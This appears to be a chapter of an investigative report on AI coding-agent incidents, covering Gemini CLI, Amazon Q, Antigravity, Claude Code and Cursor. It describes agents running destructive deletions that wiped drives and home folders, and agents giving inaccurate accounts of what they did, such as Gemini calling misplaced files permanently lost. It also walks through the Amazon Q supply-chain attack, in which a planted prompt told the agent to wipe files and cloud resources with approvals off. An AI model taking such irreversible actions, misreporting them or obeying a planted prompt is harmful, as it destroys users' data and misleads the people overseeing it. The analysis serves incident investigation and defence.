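The agent's own listing is the best evidence of what happened. Just after the `move`, the old folder contained subfolders but no files. In the Command Prompt, `move` with an asterisk moves files but leaves subfolders behind, so the folder looked as it should after a successful move, not after one that had stopped with an error. This rules out both the overwriting and the failed moves. Another reader noticed that the output showed no file called `anuraag_xyz project` on the desktop, although Gupta's explanation required one.

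The remaining explanation is that the files went to a misplaced folder. A reader called daxfohl reasoned the same way from the published session, wrote that the files had to be somewhere, "Maybe root folder", and advised Gupta to keep looking. Another reader, Ukv, guessed that `mkdir` had worked but that its path didn't lead where the agent expected. For a while daxfohl had also considered a stranger possibility, that Gemini CLI detected a destination outside the project and deleted the files instead of moving them. The session alone couldn't rule this out, but searching the whole drive for one of the missing file names could.

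Gupta eventually made such a search. The last comment in the copy on frontpage quotes his later post on the GitHub issue, where he wrote that he had found the files "in the C:\ root upon a deeper search". He apologized for the alarm, thanked another GitHub user for flagging the problem, and wrote that the agent's replies and the later analysis by Gemini and Claude had sent him down "a bad rabbit hole".

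### How the files could have reached the C: drive

Gupta's post doesn't explain why the files were there. A likely cause is the way Gemini CLI passed quotation marks to Windows.

Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. When Node.js starts another program on Windows, it must combine all the arguments into one line of text. If an argument contains quotation marks, Node.js puts a backslash before each one to mark it as part of the text. Many Windows programs understand this convention, but `cmd.exe` doesn't. The same fault garbled a folder path in an unrelated project. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot (2026), explains in *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"* that `cmd.exe` closes the quoted part too early.

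Applied to Gupta's session, the steps would be as follows:

1. The agent asks for `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`.
2. Node.js adds the backslashes, and `cmd.exe` receives `mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"`.
3. `cmd.exe` treats the backslashes as part of the path and drops the quotation marks, which leaves `\..\anuraag_xyz project\`.
4. In Windows, a path that starts with a backslash begins at the top of the current drive. There is nothing above the top, so the two dots have no effect, and the path leads to `C:\anuraag_xyz project`.
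5. `mkdir` creates that folder and returns zero.

The `move` command would go through the same changes, so it would find the folder that `mkdir` had just made and put the files in it. Both commands would succeed, but nothing would appear on the desktop.

This would explain the silent `mkdir`, the emptied folder, the bare desktop and where Gupta found the files. It would also give a second reason to reject the overwriting explanation, because the garbled path ends in a backslash. When a reader tried to move a file to a missing folder with a backslash at the end of the folder's name, the move failed with the message "The system cannot find the path specified", and the file stayed where it was.

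But this remains an inference, since neither Gupta nor Google appears to have published a diagnosis. Gupta's phrase "in the C:\ root" could mean that the files were loose at the top of the drive, whereas the quoting fault would have created a folder there called `anuraag_xyz project`. A folder is somewhat more likely anyway, because by default Windows lets an ordinary account create folders at the top of the drive but not files. Someone could easily test this by installing the July 2025 version of Gemini CLI on a Windows machine, having it run `mkdir "..\new folder"`, and looking at the top of the C: drive.

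### A later accident with better records

In July 2026 a similar command did destroy data. *[Windows] Agent Shell* (2026), a user's bug report on the Cursor forum, describes an agent that was trying to delete one temporary folder on the user's D: drive. It ran `rmdir /s /q`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and put backslashes before the quotation marks around the path. The command deleted most of the drive. A reply on behalf of Cursor confirmed that this kind of quoting can make the command delete from the top of the drive, and said the company already knew of the pattern.

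This user could show much more than Gupta could. Cursor's terminal record contained the exact command, the folder it ran in, an exit code of 32, and start and end times 41 seconds apart. The error output listed folders at the top of the drive, such as `\Program Files`, that were unrelated to the temporary folder. Windows' journal of changes to the drive also recorded about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The times in the journal matched those in the terminal record, so the user could attribute the loss to one command.

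The agent also had the exit code and the error output and, according to the user, took them to mean that the cleanup had failed because a file was in use. An agent can therefore misinterpret an exit code even when it is recorded, but the record lets someone else check the interpretation.

Gupta's computer may well have kept a journal of the same kind. Windows records a move within one drive as a change of name or parent folder, so the journal could have shown where each file went, if newer entries hadn't yet replaced the old ones. Nobody in the discussion seems to have suggested checking it.

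### Replies and corrections

Google had not answered Mashable's request for comment when Mashable published its story. The press reports don't quote any of Gemini CLI's maintainers. Readers tried individual commands, but none reported reproducing a loss of files or running the whole sequence in Gemini CLI to see where the folder would end up.

Other readers mostly criticized how Gupta had worked. He had asked the agent to make changes outside its project folder, apparently without using the optional sandbox that restricts what it can reach. Many added that he should have backed up the folder or kept it under version control. A backup would have restored his files within minutes, but it wouldn't have shown him what the agent had done with the originals. He might then have had no reason to search the drive and discover that the explanation was wrong.

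Gupta maintained that the bug was still valid from the user's point of view, though "not nearly as severe". That seems fair, since the agent put his files where he didn't expect them and then told him they were lost for good. In its apology, the agent was wrong about the loss but right that the files had gone to an unknown location. Gupta's analysis was more specific about what had happened to them, but it was incorrect.

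The correction spread much less widely than the story. In June 2026 the AI Incident Database entry still described a permanent deletion in which all but one file had been overwritten. The only press report it cites, by WinBuzzer, repeats Gupta's original analysis and doesn't mention that he found the files. Anyone who counts incidents from the database will therefore include a data loss that didn't happen.

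### Reading the disk after every write

Gupta also argued that the agent should have checked the disk after each change to confirm that the change took place, which is called a read-after-write check. This proposal doesn't depend on his explanation being right.

In the example with three files, the agent would run `dir "..\new"` after `mkdir` to check that the folder exists. It would run the same command after the `move`, when the folder should contain `a`, `b` and `c`. It would then list `test`, which should contain no files. If any listing differed, the agent would stop.

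If `mkdir` really had failed, a check between the two commands would have stopped the agent before it touched any files, while a check at the end could only have detected the damage.

These checks would also leave a record, because the output of each listing goes into the transcript and, in a terminal program, often appears on the screen. An investigator could then find when the files were last in a known place and when they first weren't. Gupta's session included one such listing, which the agent made after the `move`, and it was enough to refute his explanation.

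If the quoting fault was the cause, however, it could also have misled a careless check. It would have garbled the path in `dir "..\new"` too, so Windows would have found the folder at the top of the C: drive and listed the three files. An agent checking only whether the folder existed would have taken this as confirmation. But `dir` prints the full path above its listing, in this case `C:\new`, so a careful reader could have seen that this wasn't the desktop. A command such as `if exist`, which only tests whether something is there, would have given the same false reassurance without showing the location. A useful check therefore has to print the full path of whatever it finds.

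Checking everything could double the number of tool calls in a session. The harness could do some of the checking without the model, for instance by saving a list of the affected folders before and after each command that moves or deletes files. One reader proposed an even simpler method, always ending the name of a destination folder with a slash or backslash, so that a move to a missing folder fails with an error. That would prevent an accidental renaming, but it wouldn't have helped Gupta, whose files seem to have gone into a real folder in the wrong place.

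## The destructive prompt shipped in the Amazon Q extension, July 2025

In the Amazon Q case, an outsider wrote an instruction to wipe data and got it into an official release, whereas the Replit and Gemini CLI agents went wrong while working on their users' requests. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and is available as a free extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times. On 17 July 2025 AWS released version 1.84.0 with the instruction hidden in it.

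The extension is open source, so the attack left public traces, and a researcher outside Amazon could date most of its steps to the second. There is much less evidence about what happened next on customers' computers. AWS says the code did no harm there, which is probably true, but it has published little to support the claim.

### How an outsider got into the repository

AWS keeps the extension's code in a public repository on GitHub. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which the project's developers accept or reject. A pull request could also start an automated build, in which AWS's own CodeBuild service assembled the program from the proposed code and tested it.

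A build runs code from the pull request, so a stranger could run code on the build server before any developer had read it. The server's memory held a token, a credential for the repository. AWS (2025) explained in the security bulletin *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (AWS-2025-016) that someone had used this weakness to extract the token. The token let its holder change the code as well as read it, and AWS (2025) admitted in a second bulletin, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (AWS-2025-015), that it was "inappropriately scoped".

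The outsider put the wiping instruction in a file outside the main version of the code and altered the script that packages the extension for release, so that it would fetch the file and build it into the product. The script did this only in release builds, so ordinary tests wouldn't have shown it. When a user launched the extension, the added code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent, a separate program, with its approval prompts turned off, and give it the instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

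The first public report was 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, based on an interview with someone who claimed responsibility. This person said they had opened a pull request at the end of June from "a random account with no existing access" and had received "admin credentials on a silver platter". They also said they had made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. No public record confirms that the defect was deliberate. *CodeBreach*, by the security company Wiz, attributes the failure to a typo, but a deliberate mistake could look the same in the code.

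### Bargury's timeline

Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, read the interview and searched for the commits. He published his findings on his blog, mbgsec (2025), and Zenity republished them as Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52:36 | The account lkmanka58 posts a complaint in the repository that Amazon Q is deceptive and useless |
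| 13 July, 19:26:27 | A second account commits a new file, with nothing visibly wrong in it |
| 13 July, 19:41:44 | An AWS automation account creates a tag named `stability` |
| 13 July, 20:10:57 | lkmanka58 commits the wiping instruction into the new file |
| 13 July, 20:30:24 | lkmanka58 commits the change to the packaging script on the main branch |
| 17 July, 20:29:22 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
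| 18 July, 23:21:03 | The project's developers revert the change to the packaging script |
| 19 July, 03:58:38 | AWS releases version 1.85.0, without the malicious code |
| 21 July, 23:15:55 | lkmanka58 posts a cryptic complaint about coding agents, in Turkish, on GitHub's community forum |
| 23 July, 14:02:16 | 404 Media publishes its story |

Going by these times, the preparation in the repository took just over an hour on a Sunday evening, and version 1.84.0 was the newest for about 31.5 hours.

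Bargury relied mainly on GH Archive, which keeps a public log of GitHub events. Each entry gives the account, the time and the type of event, and some include details such as the text of a post or the hashes of new commits. So he could still read the complaint of 13 July after someone had deleted it from the repository.

The hashes were even more useful. If someone deletes a tag, which is a name that points to a commit, GitHub still stores the commit, and anyone who knows its hash can open it. Bargury used the hash to read the file with the wiping instruction after the `stability` tag had disappeared. The hash also rules out any later edit to the file.

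A matching hash doesn't prove that a commit's author name or date is true, because Git, the software that manages the repository, accepts whatever the person making the commit enters. Bargury noticed that the change to the packaging script had the same message and author date as an apparently harmless commit by the second account. The commit times in the table are therefore weaker evidence than the times of events that GitHub recorded, such as the posts. In the table, the tag appears 29 minutes before the commit that contained the instruction, yet the packaging script fetched the instruction from that tag. Somebody must have pointed the tag at the later commit, unless the commit's time is wrong.

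### When AWS knew

Some press accounts give a later date for the discovery. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, wrote that security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that the company released version 1.85.0 the next day. In Bargury's timeline, the developers had already removed the malicious change on 18 July, and 1.85.0 came out a few hours later.

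Bargury's dates are more reliable because he took them from the repository. The press dates may come from AWS's bulletin, which first appeared at 6 pm Pacific time on 23 July (24 July in UTC). The bulletin described the researchers' report, the investigation and the new release in order but dated none of them, so a reader could easily have assumed that they had all just happened. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* dates the bulletin too early, to 19 July.

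If Toulas's dates were right, AWS would have warned its customers on the day it learned of the problem. By Bargury's dates, AWS warned them about five days after removing the code, and only after the press had reported the story. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* points out that an earlier notice would have let customers immediately scan their computers for signs of trouble, and that AWS's spokespeople wouldn't explain the delay on the record. The delay also made it harder to find out what had happened, since traces on a computer in daily use don't last.

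It is still unclear what alerted the developers on 18 July. AWS credits security researchers. Corey Quinn, who comments on Amazon's cloud business at Last Week in AWS, wrote that AWS found out because a reporter asked questions. The change that removed the malicious code had three reviewers, which Bargury found unusual for this project, so the developers probably understood that the problem was serious.

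### What the public traces couldn't settle

Bargury never found the pull request that exposed the token. He searched GH Archive for activity by lkmanka58 in the repository in June and got no results. This doesn't refute the hacker's story, because the search covered only that account and the hacker had spoken of a random account. Bargury later reported on mbgsec that there were no deleted pull requests from June. But the pull request may never have looked suspicious. As The Stack explained, an attacker can open a harmless pull request, add the malicious part just long enough for the build to run, and then erase it from the branch's history. Without the pull request, outsiders can't tell when the hacker took the token, or whether anyone else had taken it earlier.

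Bargury also couldn't determine who had created the `stability` tag. The event appeared under AWS's automation account, and GH Archive listed the type of pusher as "user", so he thought a person might have triggered the automation by hand. That field is weak evidence, because GitHub uses it to distinguish ordinary accounts from deploy keys, which are credentials tied to one repository. A simpler explanation is that the stolen token belonged to the automation account, so anything the hacker did with it appeared under that account's name. Wiz later found a similar setup in another AWS project, where the build server's token belonged to an automation account that also published releases.

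The second account's role is uncertain too. The hacker put the instruction into a file that this account had apparently created 44 minutes earlier, and copied details from another of its commits. Bargury asked whether the account's owner was a bystander whose work the hacker had used as cover. That seems quite possible, since the hacker could also have made the first commit and entered someone else's name. GitHub's internal logs might show which credential was used to push each commit, but outsiders can't read them.

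AWS named two projects whose tokens the attacker had extracted, the AWS Toolkit for Visual Studio Code and the AWS SDK for .NET. The toolkit's repository contains Amazon Q and other tools, so even one token gave the attacker access to several tools. Bargury told The Stack that the underlying flaw had affected well over two repositories. He suspected that AWS named only two because it had found no signs of intrusion in the others.

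He thought the attacker was skilled, despite the ranting posts, because the attacker had studied the build scripts, separated the instruction from the code that fetched it, and made the changes on a quiet day. He found it strange that someone with this much access would use it only to draw attention, and he wondered whether there had been other intrusions that AWS had fixed silently or missed.

### Deleted evidence and five questions for AWS

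While Bargury was still working, the account lkmanka58 disappeared along with its repositories. The day before, he had looked at one dating from 13 June that contained experiments with logging in to AWS from GitHub's automation. GH Archive still listed three pushes to it, but he could no longer open the code. A commit from a deleted tag can be recovered with its hash, but only while the repository exists.

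The public record doesn't show whether the hacker or GitHub removed the account. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting pull requests and other activity by the attacker. Bargury said that AWS had asked GitHub to delete issues, the public posts in which users report problems. AWS also withdrew version 1.84.0 from the extension marketplace, which Quinn described as an attempt to erase the incident.

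That last criticism is unfair, because leaving a malicious version available would have put more people at risk. AWS also published a hash of the 1.84.0 file in its revised bulletin, so anyone with a saved copy can check that it is authentic. Having issues deleted is harder to justify, because complaints don't put users' computers at risk. Even if AWS kept private copies of everything, outsiders have to rely on AWS for evidence about its own failure.

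Bargury put five questions to the company through The Stack. In substance, they were:

1. When did the attacker take the tokens, and through which pull requests?
2. Did the token work for one repository or across all of AWS's repositories on GitHub?
3. Which repositories had the flaw, and for how long?
4. What else did AWS ask GitHub to delete, apart from the issues?
5. How did AWS find the intrusion, and would it share its searches so that others could run them?

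AWS doesn't seem to have answered them directly. It came closest to answering the fifth in its CodeBuild bulletin, which advised customers to check their GitHub logs for unusual activity by the credentials they had given to CodeBuild. AWS probably did a similar search itself, but no one else could repeat it.

Wiz's later research bears on the second and third questions. In August 2025, Wiz found four more AWS repositories where a stranger could start a build, this time because of a mistake in the filter meant to stop them. Wiz took over one as a demonstration. That repository's token gave full administrative control over several related repositories, three of them private. This makes Bargury's suspicion of wider access more plausible, but it doesn't show what the July token could do, because that was a different token.

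### How AWS's account changed

AWS's bulletin on the extension went through at least three versions in two days. In the first, from the evening of 23 July, AWS said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that it "did not affect any production services or end-users". This was misleading, since the change had gone out in an official release six days earlier. The bulletin itself listed version 1.84 as affected.

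In the second version, which Toulas quotes in an article of 25 July, AWS no longer called the change an attempt and said it had identified a commit through "a deeper forensic analysis". AWS revised the text again that evening. In the third version, it acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension, and explained that a syntax error kept the code from changing anything on customers' systems. According to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*, this suggests that the code could have done damage if its author had written it correctly.

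The advice to customers also became firmer. A spokesperson first told reporters that customers did not need to take further action for the two repositories and could install version 1.85 "as an added precaution". The final bulletin tells customers to remove every installation of 1.84.0, including modified copies.

AWS announced on 23 July that no users were affected and published its reason two days later. It may already have known about the syntax error when it made the announcement, but readers of the first bulletin could not judge whether its conclusion was justified.

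### Did the code run, did the agent start, and did anyone lose data?

These three questions need different evidence, and the answer to the first differs from the likely answers to the other two. Reports of this incident often treat them as a single question.

The malicious code in the extension did run. Amazon wrote in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, in an entry reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), that the code "executes when the extension is launched" but that its call to the command-line agent fails. Wiz also concluded that the code had executed on users' machines. The bulletin's statement that the code "was unsuccessful in executing" seems to contradict this, but AWS probably meant the call to the agent. Nobody has published how many machines ran the code. The figure of 964,000 counts all installations since the extension first appeared, and many of those users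 would never have received version 1.84.0.

It is harder to establish whether the agent started. The Stack reported that "the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customer endpoints", meaning customers' computers, but it didn't reproduce a log or name a customer. Security software often records the full text of each command a program issues. Such a record of the prompt would prove that the extension had tried to start the agent, but the agent might still have rejected the command.

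AWS inspected the code and found the syntax error, which is its evidence on this point. A syntax error in ordinary code normally causes the same failure every time, so inspection can be good evidence of what happened. Nobody could have worked out from the instruction alone what the agent would do with it, but if the error came before the agent started, AWS didn't need to predict the model's behaviour.

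AWS didn't specify where the error was or which operating systems it had checked. If the error was in the command that the extension passed to the system, Windows, macOS and Linux might have handled it differently. In Gupta's Gemini CLI session, a difference of this kind may have sent his files to the wrong place. Someone could settle the matter by installing 1.84.0 and the command-line agent on isolated machines running each system, launching the extension, and recording whether the agent started. AWS may have done this, but the bulletin mentions only an inspection.

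No customer is known to have reported losing data. A wiped home folder is hard to overlook, so the lack of reports is some evidence that the agent didn't carry out the instruction, though a user might not have connected a smaller loss with an extension update. Even if the agent had started, the model might have refused to delete anything.

Quinn argued that AWS couldn't know whether customers had lost data. The instruction told the agent to record its deletions in a file in the temporary folder of the machine it was wiping. AWS had no access to those files, so in his view it was only assuming that nothing had happened. His objection was reasonable when he wrote it on 23 July, before AWS had mentioned the syntax error.

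Besides the file in the temporary folder, AWS's own systems could have held records. The instruction also targeted cloud resources, and a command to shut down a server or delete a user account in AWS goes through those systems. CloudTrail, the service that logs activity in AWS accounts, records such commands by default, but it records the deletion of individual stored files only if the customer has turned that on. Every successful start of the agent would also have sent the same distinctive text to the model on AWS's servers, so AWS could have searched its logs for that text if it kept the requests (a later section covers what Amazon's coding tools now record). AWS hasn't mentioned making such a search, though finding nothing would have been good evidence that the agent had never received the instruction on any customer's machine.

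The syntax error and the lack of complaints make it very unlikely that anyone lost data. The likely lack of damage is due to the hacker's mistake or restraint, not to any protection in the product. At least one incident database already has this wrong. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) attributes the lack of damage to "safeguards".

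### A better-supported finding in January 2026

AWS gave stronger support for a similar claim after Wiz's research on the build filters. Wiz reported the problem on 25 August 2025, and AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours. AWS had added a protection to CodeBuild after the July attack, but it didn't cover the process from which Wiz extracted its token. AWS closed that gap too.

AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), a bulletin published on 15 January, stated that nobody except Wiz had exploited the mistake. This time AWS cited evidence, saying it had examined the logs of the public build repositories and the associated CloudTrail logs.

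These were the right records for the question because an attacker could exploit the faulty filter only by starting a build, and the builds ran on AWS's own service. An investigator could list the builds from the period when the filter was faulty and look for any that came from an account outside the approved list. The search should also turn up one known intrusion, Wiz's build. Finding that build and no others would be better evidence that nobody else had exploited the filter than finding nothing, since an empty result might mean the investigator had looked in the wrong place.

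Outsiders still have to take part of the January finding on trust, because AWS didn't publish its searches or say how far back the logs went. They could have checked some of it themselves, since according to Wiz anyone could read the build logs of projects that AWS had set to public. The finding covers only the faulty filters, so it doesn't answer Bargury's question about how long the earlier flaw had been open, or who else might have used it.

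The July claim was harder to prove because any damage would have been on computers that AWS didn't control, and AWS's own logs couldn't have directly ruled out every local deletion. But AWS could have named the records it did hold, as it later did in January, and told customers which traces to look for on their own machines. The final July bulletin includes instructions for updating the extension but not for checking whether the agent had ever started.

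## Deleted drives and home folders: Google Antigravity and Claude Code, late 2025

In November 2025 the coding agent in Antigravity, a code editor Google had launched nine days earlier, apparently emptied a whole drive when it was supposed to clear a small cache folder. That autumn, three Claude Code users also reported losing their home folders or nearly everything on their machines. All of these agents ran on the users' own computers, so a deletion could also erase the records of what happened.

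### The empty D: drive

The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies the Antigravity user as Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who knows a little web programming. He was building an app to rate photos and sort them into folders, and had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking for approval. When he wanted to restart the app's server, the agent told him that they needed to delete the cache first, according to Landymore's *Google's AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology*. After the agent ran the deletion, he found his D: drive empty. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026) dates the incident to 27 November.

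Tassos asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete everything on the drive. It answered that he hadn't, and that its command "appears to have incorrectly targeted the root of your D: drive" (the drive's top level). It said it had found this in its logs, a claim assessed in a later section.

He posted the conversation on Reddit with a video, which Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* describes as 11 minutes long. Both mainly show what the agent wrote afterwards. A commenter who had watched the video noted in the forum thread *computer, please do something* that Antigravity hid the model's reasoning and the output of its commands, which made it impossible to check what had gone wrong.

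Tassos tried to recover his files with Recuva, but the program couldn't restore his pictures and videos. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) reports that he lost everything on the drive. The Register, which interviewed him, adds that he had backed up most of it on another drive.

Some readers suspected he had made the story up. An empty drive and an apology don't prove that the agent's command caused the loss, especially since he had worded his question as if it had. Still, Google didn't dispute his account, and later reports describe very similar accidents.

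A Google spokesperson told The Register that the company was "actively investigating what this developer encountered". Google doesn't appear to have published a finding. The AI Incident Database entry, created four months after the loss, still records only that Google was investigating.

### Which command ran?

Both the AI Incident Database and How-To Geek give the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The Cursor accident of July 2026 involved the same deletion command, but here it targeted a whole drive. How-To Geek also blames a "path parsing error", which is inconsistent with the command it quotes. If the agent wrote `d:\`, Windows parsed the path correctly and deleted what the command specified.

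The agent's own messages are no clearer. In a later message, reproduced in 3DTested's *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire HDD without permission in catastrophic failure*, it wrote that the command "was critically mishandled by the system". That implies the agent wrote the right folder and something else changed the target. The version with `d:\` may therefore describe what the command deleted, not what the agent wrote. The agent also wrongly said that `/q` made the deletion bypass the Recycle Bin, and How-To Geek repeated this. `rmdir` bypasses the Recycle Bin with or without `/q`, which, according to Microsoft, only suppresses the confirmation.

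A longer version of the command appears in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces:

`rmdir /s /q D:\ETSY 2025\Antigravity Projects\Image Selector\client\node_modules.vite`

This copy is probably missing a backslash. Vite, a common tool for building web apps, normally keeps its cache in `node_modules\.vite`, and some forums drop a backslash that comes before a full stop.

A popular theory was that the spaces in the folder names had cut the path short at `D:\` because the command has no quotation marks. One reader tested this with the same path on a Z: drive, leaving out `/q` so that Windows would prompt for confirmation. Windows tried to delete `Z:\ETSY`, not the whole drive, and then failed to find three further fragments of the path. If this command had run exactly as written, Tassos would have lost at most one folder.

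### How a folder could become a drive

The model may have written the wrong path. One reader suggested that the agent had tried to delete the cache folder, failed, and tried again one folder higher each time until it reached the top of the drive. Another suggested a stray space after `D:\`. Language models produce text in small chunks, many of which begin with a space, and Windows would treat `D:\` followed by a space as a complete target.

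A quoting error is more likely. Three of the folder names in the longer command contain spaces, so a correct command needs quotation marks around the path. Agents on Windows often work in PowerShell, where `rmdir` is short for a different command that doesn't accept `/s /q`. To use those options, the agent has to call the Command Prompt from PowerShell, which can put one pair of quotation marks inside another:

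`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\my app\.vite\""`

Here the model itself has put backslashes before the inner quotation marks, as Node.js may have done in Gupta's Gemini CLI session. PowerShell doesn't treat a backslash as an escape character, so it ends the quoted text at the second quotation mark. The Command Prompt then receives `rmdir /s /q \`, with the rest of the path after it as separate items. The bare backslash again means the top of the current drive, so the command begins deleting there.

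Gizmochina's *Single character in AI-generated script wipes developer's hard drive* (2026) describes the same error in a script from OpenAI's Codex. The script was meant to remove some Python cache folders, but its path became a single backslash, so it deleted the contents of the user's F: drive.

The agent may also have run a command in the wrong working folder (the folder the shell is in). This makes no difference to a command with a full path, but `rmdir /s /q .`, where the dot means the current folder, would empty the D: drive if the shell were at the top of it.

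An investigator could tell these explanations apart by comparing the string the model produced with the exact string the harness passed to the shell. The harness should also have recorded the working folder.

| What went wrong | String from the model | String passed to the shell | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the wrong path | `rmdir /s /q D:\` | Identical | Error messages list paths starting with `D:\` |
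| The harness altered the quotation marks | A correct command | Different | Running the model's string by hand deletes only the cache |
| The shell misread the model's quotation marks | The right folder, with backslashes before the inner quotation marks | Identical | Error messages list paths starting with a bare `\` |
| The command ran in the wrong folder | `rmdir /s /q .` | Identical | The recorded working folder is `D:\` |

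The error messages are useful because `rmdir` prints a line for each item it can't delete, and the line seems to begin with the path as the command received it. Windows keeps a protected folder called `System Volume Information` at the top of most drives, so an attempt to delete a whole drive should produce at least one such line. In Tassos's case, that line might have shown whether the command's target was `D:\` or `\`.

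### A similar accident with the command intact

A Cursor user had an accident of this kind in June 2026 and recovered the records. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the user describes asking the agent to move a project folder from the desktop to the D: drive. The agent moved it, tried to remove the empty original, and deleted much of the C: drive instead. The user had to reinstall Windows but first copied Cursor's data folder, which had survived.

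The copy contained a database that included the command. The command had the right path, with backslashes before the inner quotation marks. The database also held about 95 kilobytes of output, mostly "access denied" messages for files in the Program Files folder. In the messages the user reproduces, the paths begin with a bare backslash instead of `C:\`, which is what would happen if the shell had misread the quotation marks. The model had therefore chosen the right folder but quoted its path incorrectly. A reply on Cursor's behalf said this matched behaviour the company already knew about.

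One step before the `rmdir` command, the agent had deleted a file with a dedicated tool, and the database recorded that the user had accepted that step. It recorded no decision for the `rmdir` command, which fits the user's statement that commands were running automatically. Cursor also keeps a separate table of files that its AI has deleted, but the table covers only deletions made with the dedicated tool, so it didn't include this loss.

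The user says that a command that ran at 21:56 matches log entries recording the disappearance of folders that Cursor was watching, but those entries are from 22:09 and 22:18, 13 and 22 minutes later. A slow deletion could explain the delay, but the report gives no end time for the command.

The July 2026 report *[Windows] Agent Shell*, described earlier, does give one, along with the working folder. The shell was running in the temporary folder it was trying to delete, and the user thought this had helped the deletion spread. But according to Microsoft, `rmdir` can't delete the folder it is running in and instead reports that another process is using it. The temporary folder therefore survived because it was the working folder, and the deletion spread to the rest of the drive because of the quoting.

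### Three Claude Code deletions

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* retells three Claude Code cases from two GitHub issues and a Reddit post. Docker sells software that isolates agents from the user's files, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. All three cases involved `rm -rf`, the deletion command from the photo shop example.

Mike Wolak reported the earliest of these accidents on 21 October. He was running Ubuntu Linux inside Windows and lost every file that belonged to his user account. Docker describes thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, but doesn't give the exact command that produced them.

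The output narrows down the possible commands. On Ubuntu, `rm` blocks a plain `rm -rf /` by default but not `rm -rf /*`, because the shell replaces the asterisk with the names of all the top-level folders before `rm` starts. The agent could have written `/*` outright, put a stray space in the middle of a longer path, or used a variable that turned out to be empty, as in `rm -rf "$CACHE"/*`. All of these would produce the same errors, so the output can't show which mistake the agent made.

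It can, however, rule out the command given in Yurukusa's *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory*, which seems to describe the same case. That command is `rm -rf ~/`, where `~` means the user's home folder, and it wouldn't have tried to delete anything in `/bin` or `/etc`.

Wolak had not turned off Claude Code's approval prompts. Docker suggests that the permission check failed to detect how much the command would delete, and that Wolak then approved it. A record of the prompt he saw would show whether he could have noticed the danger himself.

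In the 28 November case, the command survived. According to Docker, the agent had earlier created a folder named `~` by mistake and was trying to remove it when it ran `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced the `~` with the path of the home folder before `rm` received it. Writing `rm -rf ./~` would have deleted the right folder. Without a record of the earlier step, an investigator would mistake the command for a decision to delete the home folder.

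In the December case, which Willison quoted, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The command deleted the user's documents, application data and stored passwords. The exact command is public because the user gave a log to Claude, which identified the command and pointed to the `~/` at the end. Docker discusses at length the option that turns off approval prompts but doesn't establish whether this user had chosen it.

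Docker writes that nobody knows exactly why the model added `~/`, and guesses that it may have copied a pattern from its training data. The November case suggests that the repository may instead have contained a folder literally named `~`. The agent could have seen it listed next to `tests`, `patches` and `plan`, and meant to delete four project folders. A listing from just before the deletion would confirm or refute this, but neither Docker nor Willison reproduces one.

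Similar errors continued with newer models. The CyberSec Guru describes a 2026 case in which Claude Code, running the model Fable 5, was clearing an application cache for a project that makes 3D records of old inscriptions in Bengaluru. Claude Code mishandled nested quotation marks and deleted the project's data.

### When the deletion includes the transcript

Claude Code keeps its transcripts in the home folder, so the transcript of the December session was among the files targeted by the command run in that session. Docker lists Claude Code's settings and login details among the losses and notes that the agent could no longer connect to Anthropic. Yet the user still had a log to give to Claude. It may have been text still visible in the terminal window, or the transcript may have survived, since Willison writes that the agent deleted "most of" the Mac.

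Users have little chance of recovering a deleted transcript. With most modern solid-state drives, the operating system reports free space to the drive, which then clears it. Recovery programs may find the names of files but not their contents.

The operating system also affects what survives. Windows normally refuses to delete a file while a program has it open, which may be why Cursor's database survived the loss of the C: drive in June 2026. On Macs and Linux, `rm` can delete open files. If a harness saves each tool call only after the command has finished, its transcript folder may no longer exist by then.

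Antigravity's files are in the home folder too. *Incident report* (2026), an unverified user report from June 2026, places transcripts in `~/.gemini/antigravity-ide/conversations/` and logs in a separate folder. It doesn't mention how long Antigravity keeps them. On Windows the home folder is normally on the C: drive, but Tassos lost the D: drive. If the November 2025 version used a similar location, his transcript probably survived. He was in fact able to keep questioning the agent about what it had done. The transcript might have contained the exact command, but he doesn't seem to have published it.

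A local record can also fail when nothing has been deleted. *Incident report* is a user's account of losing hours of work when Antigravity crashed. The user searched the computer for traces of the session, but the crash log and the log of text changes in its folder were both empty. The report confidently attributes the crash to the agent keeping its work in memory and refusing to save it, but this is a guess, because nothing in the logs supports it.

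### Asking the vendor to look

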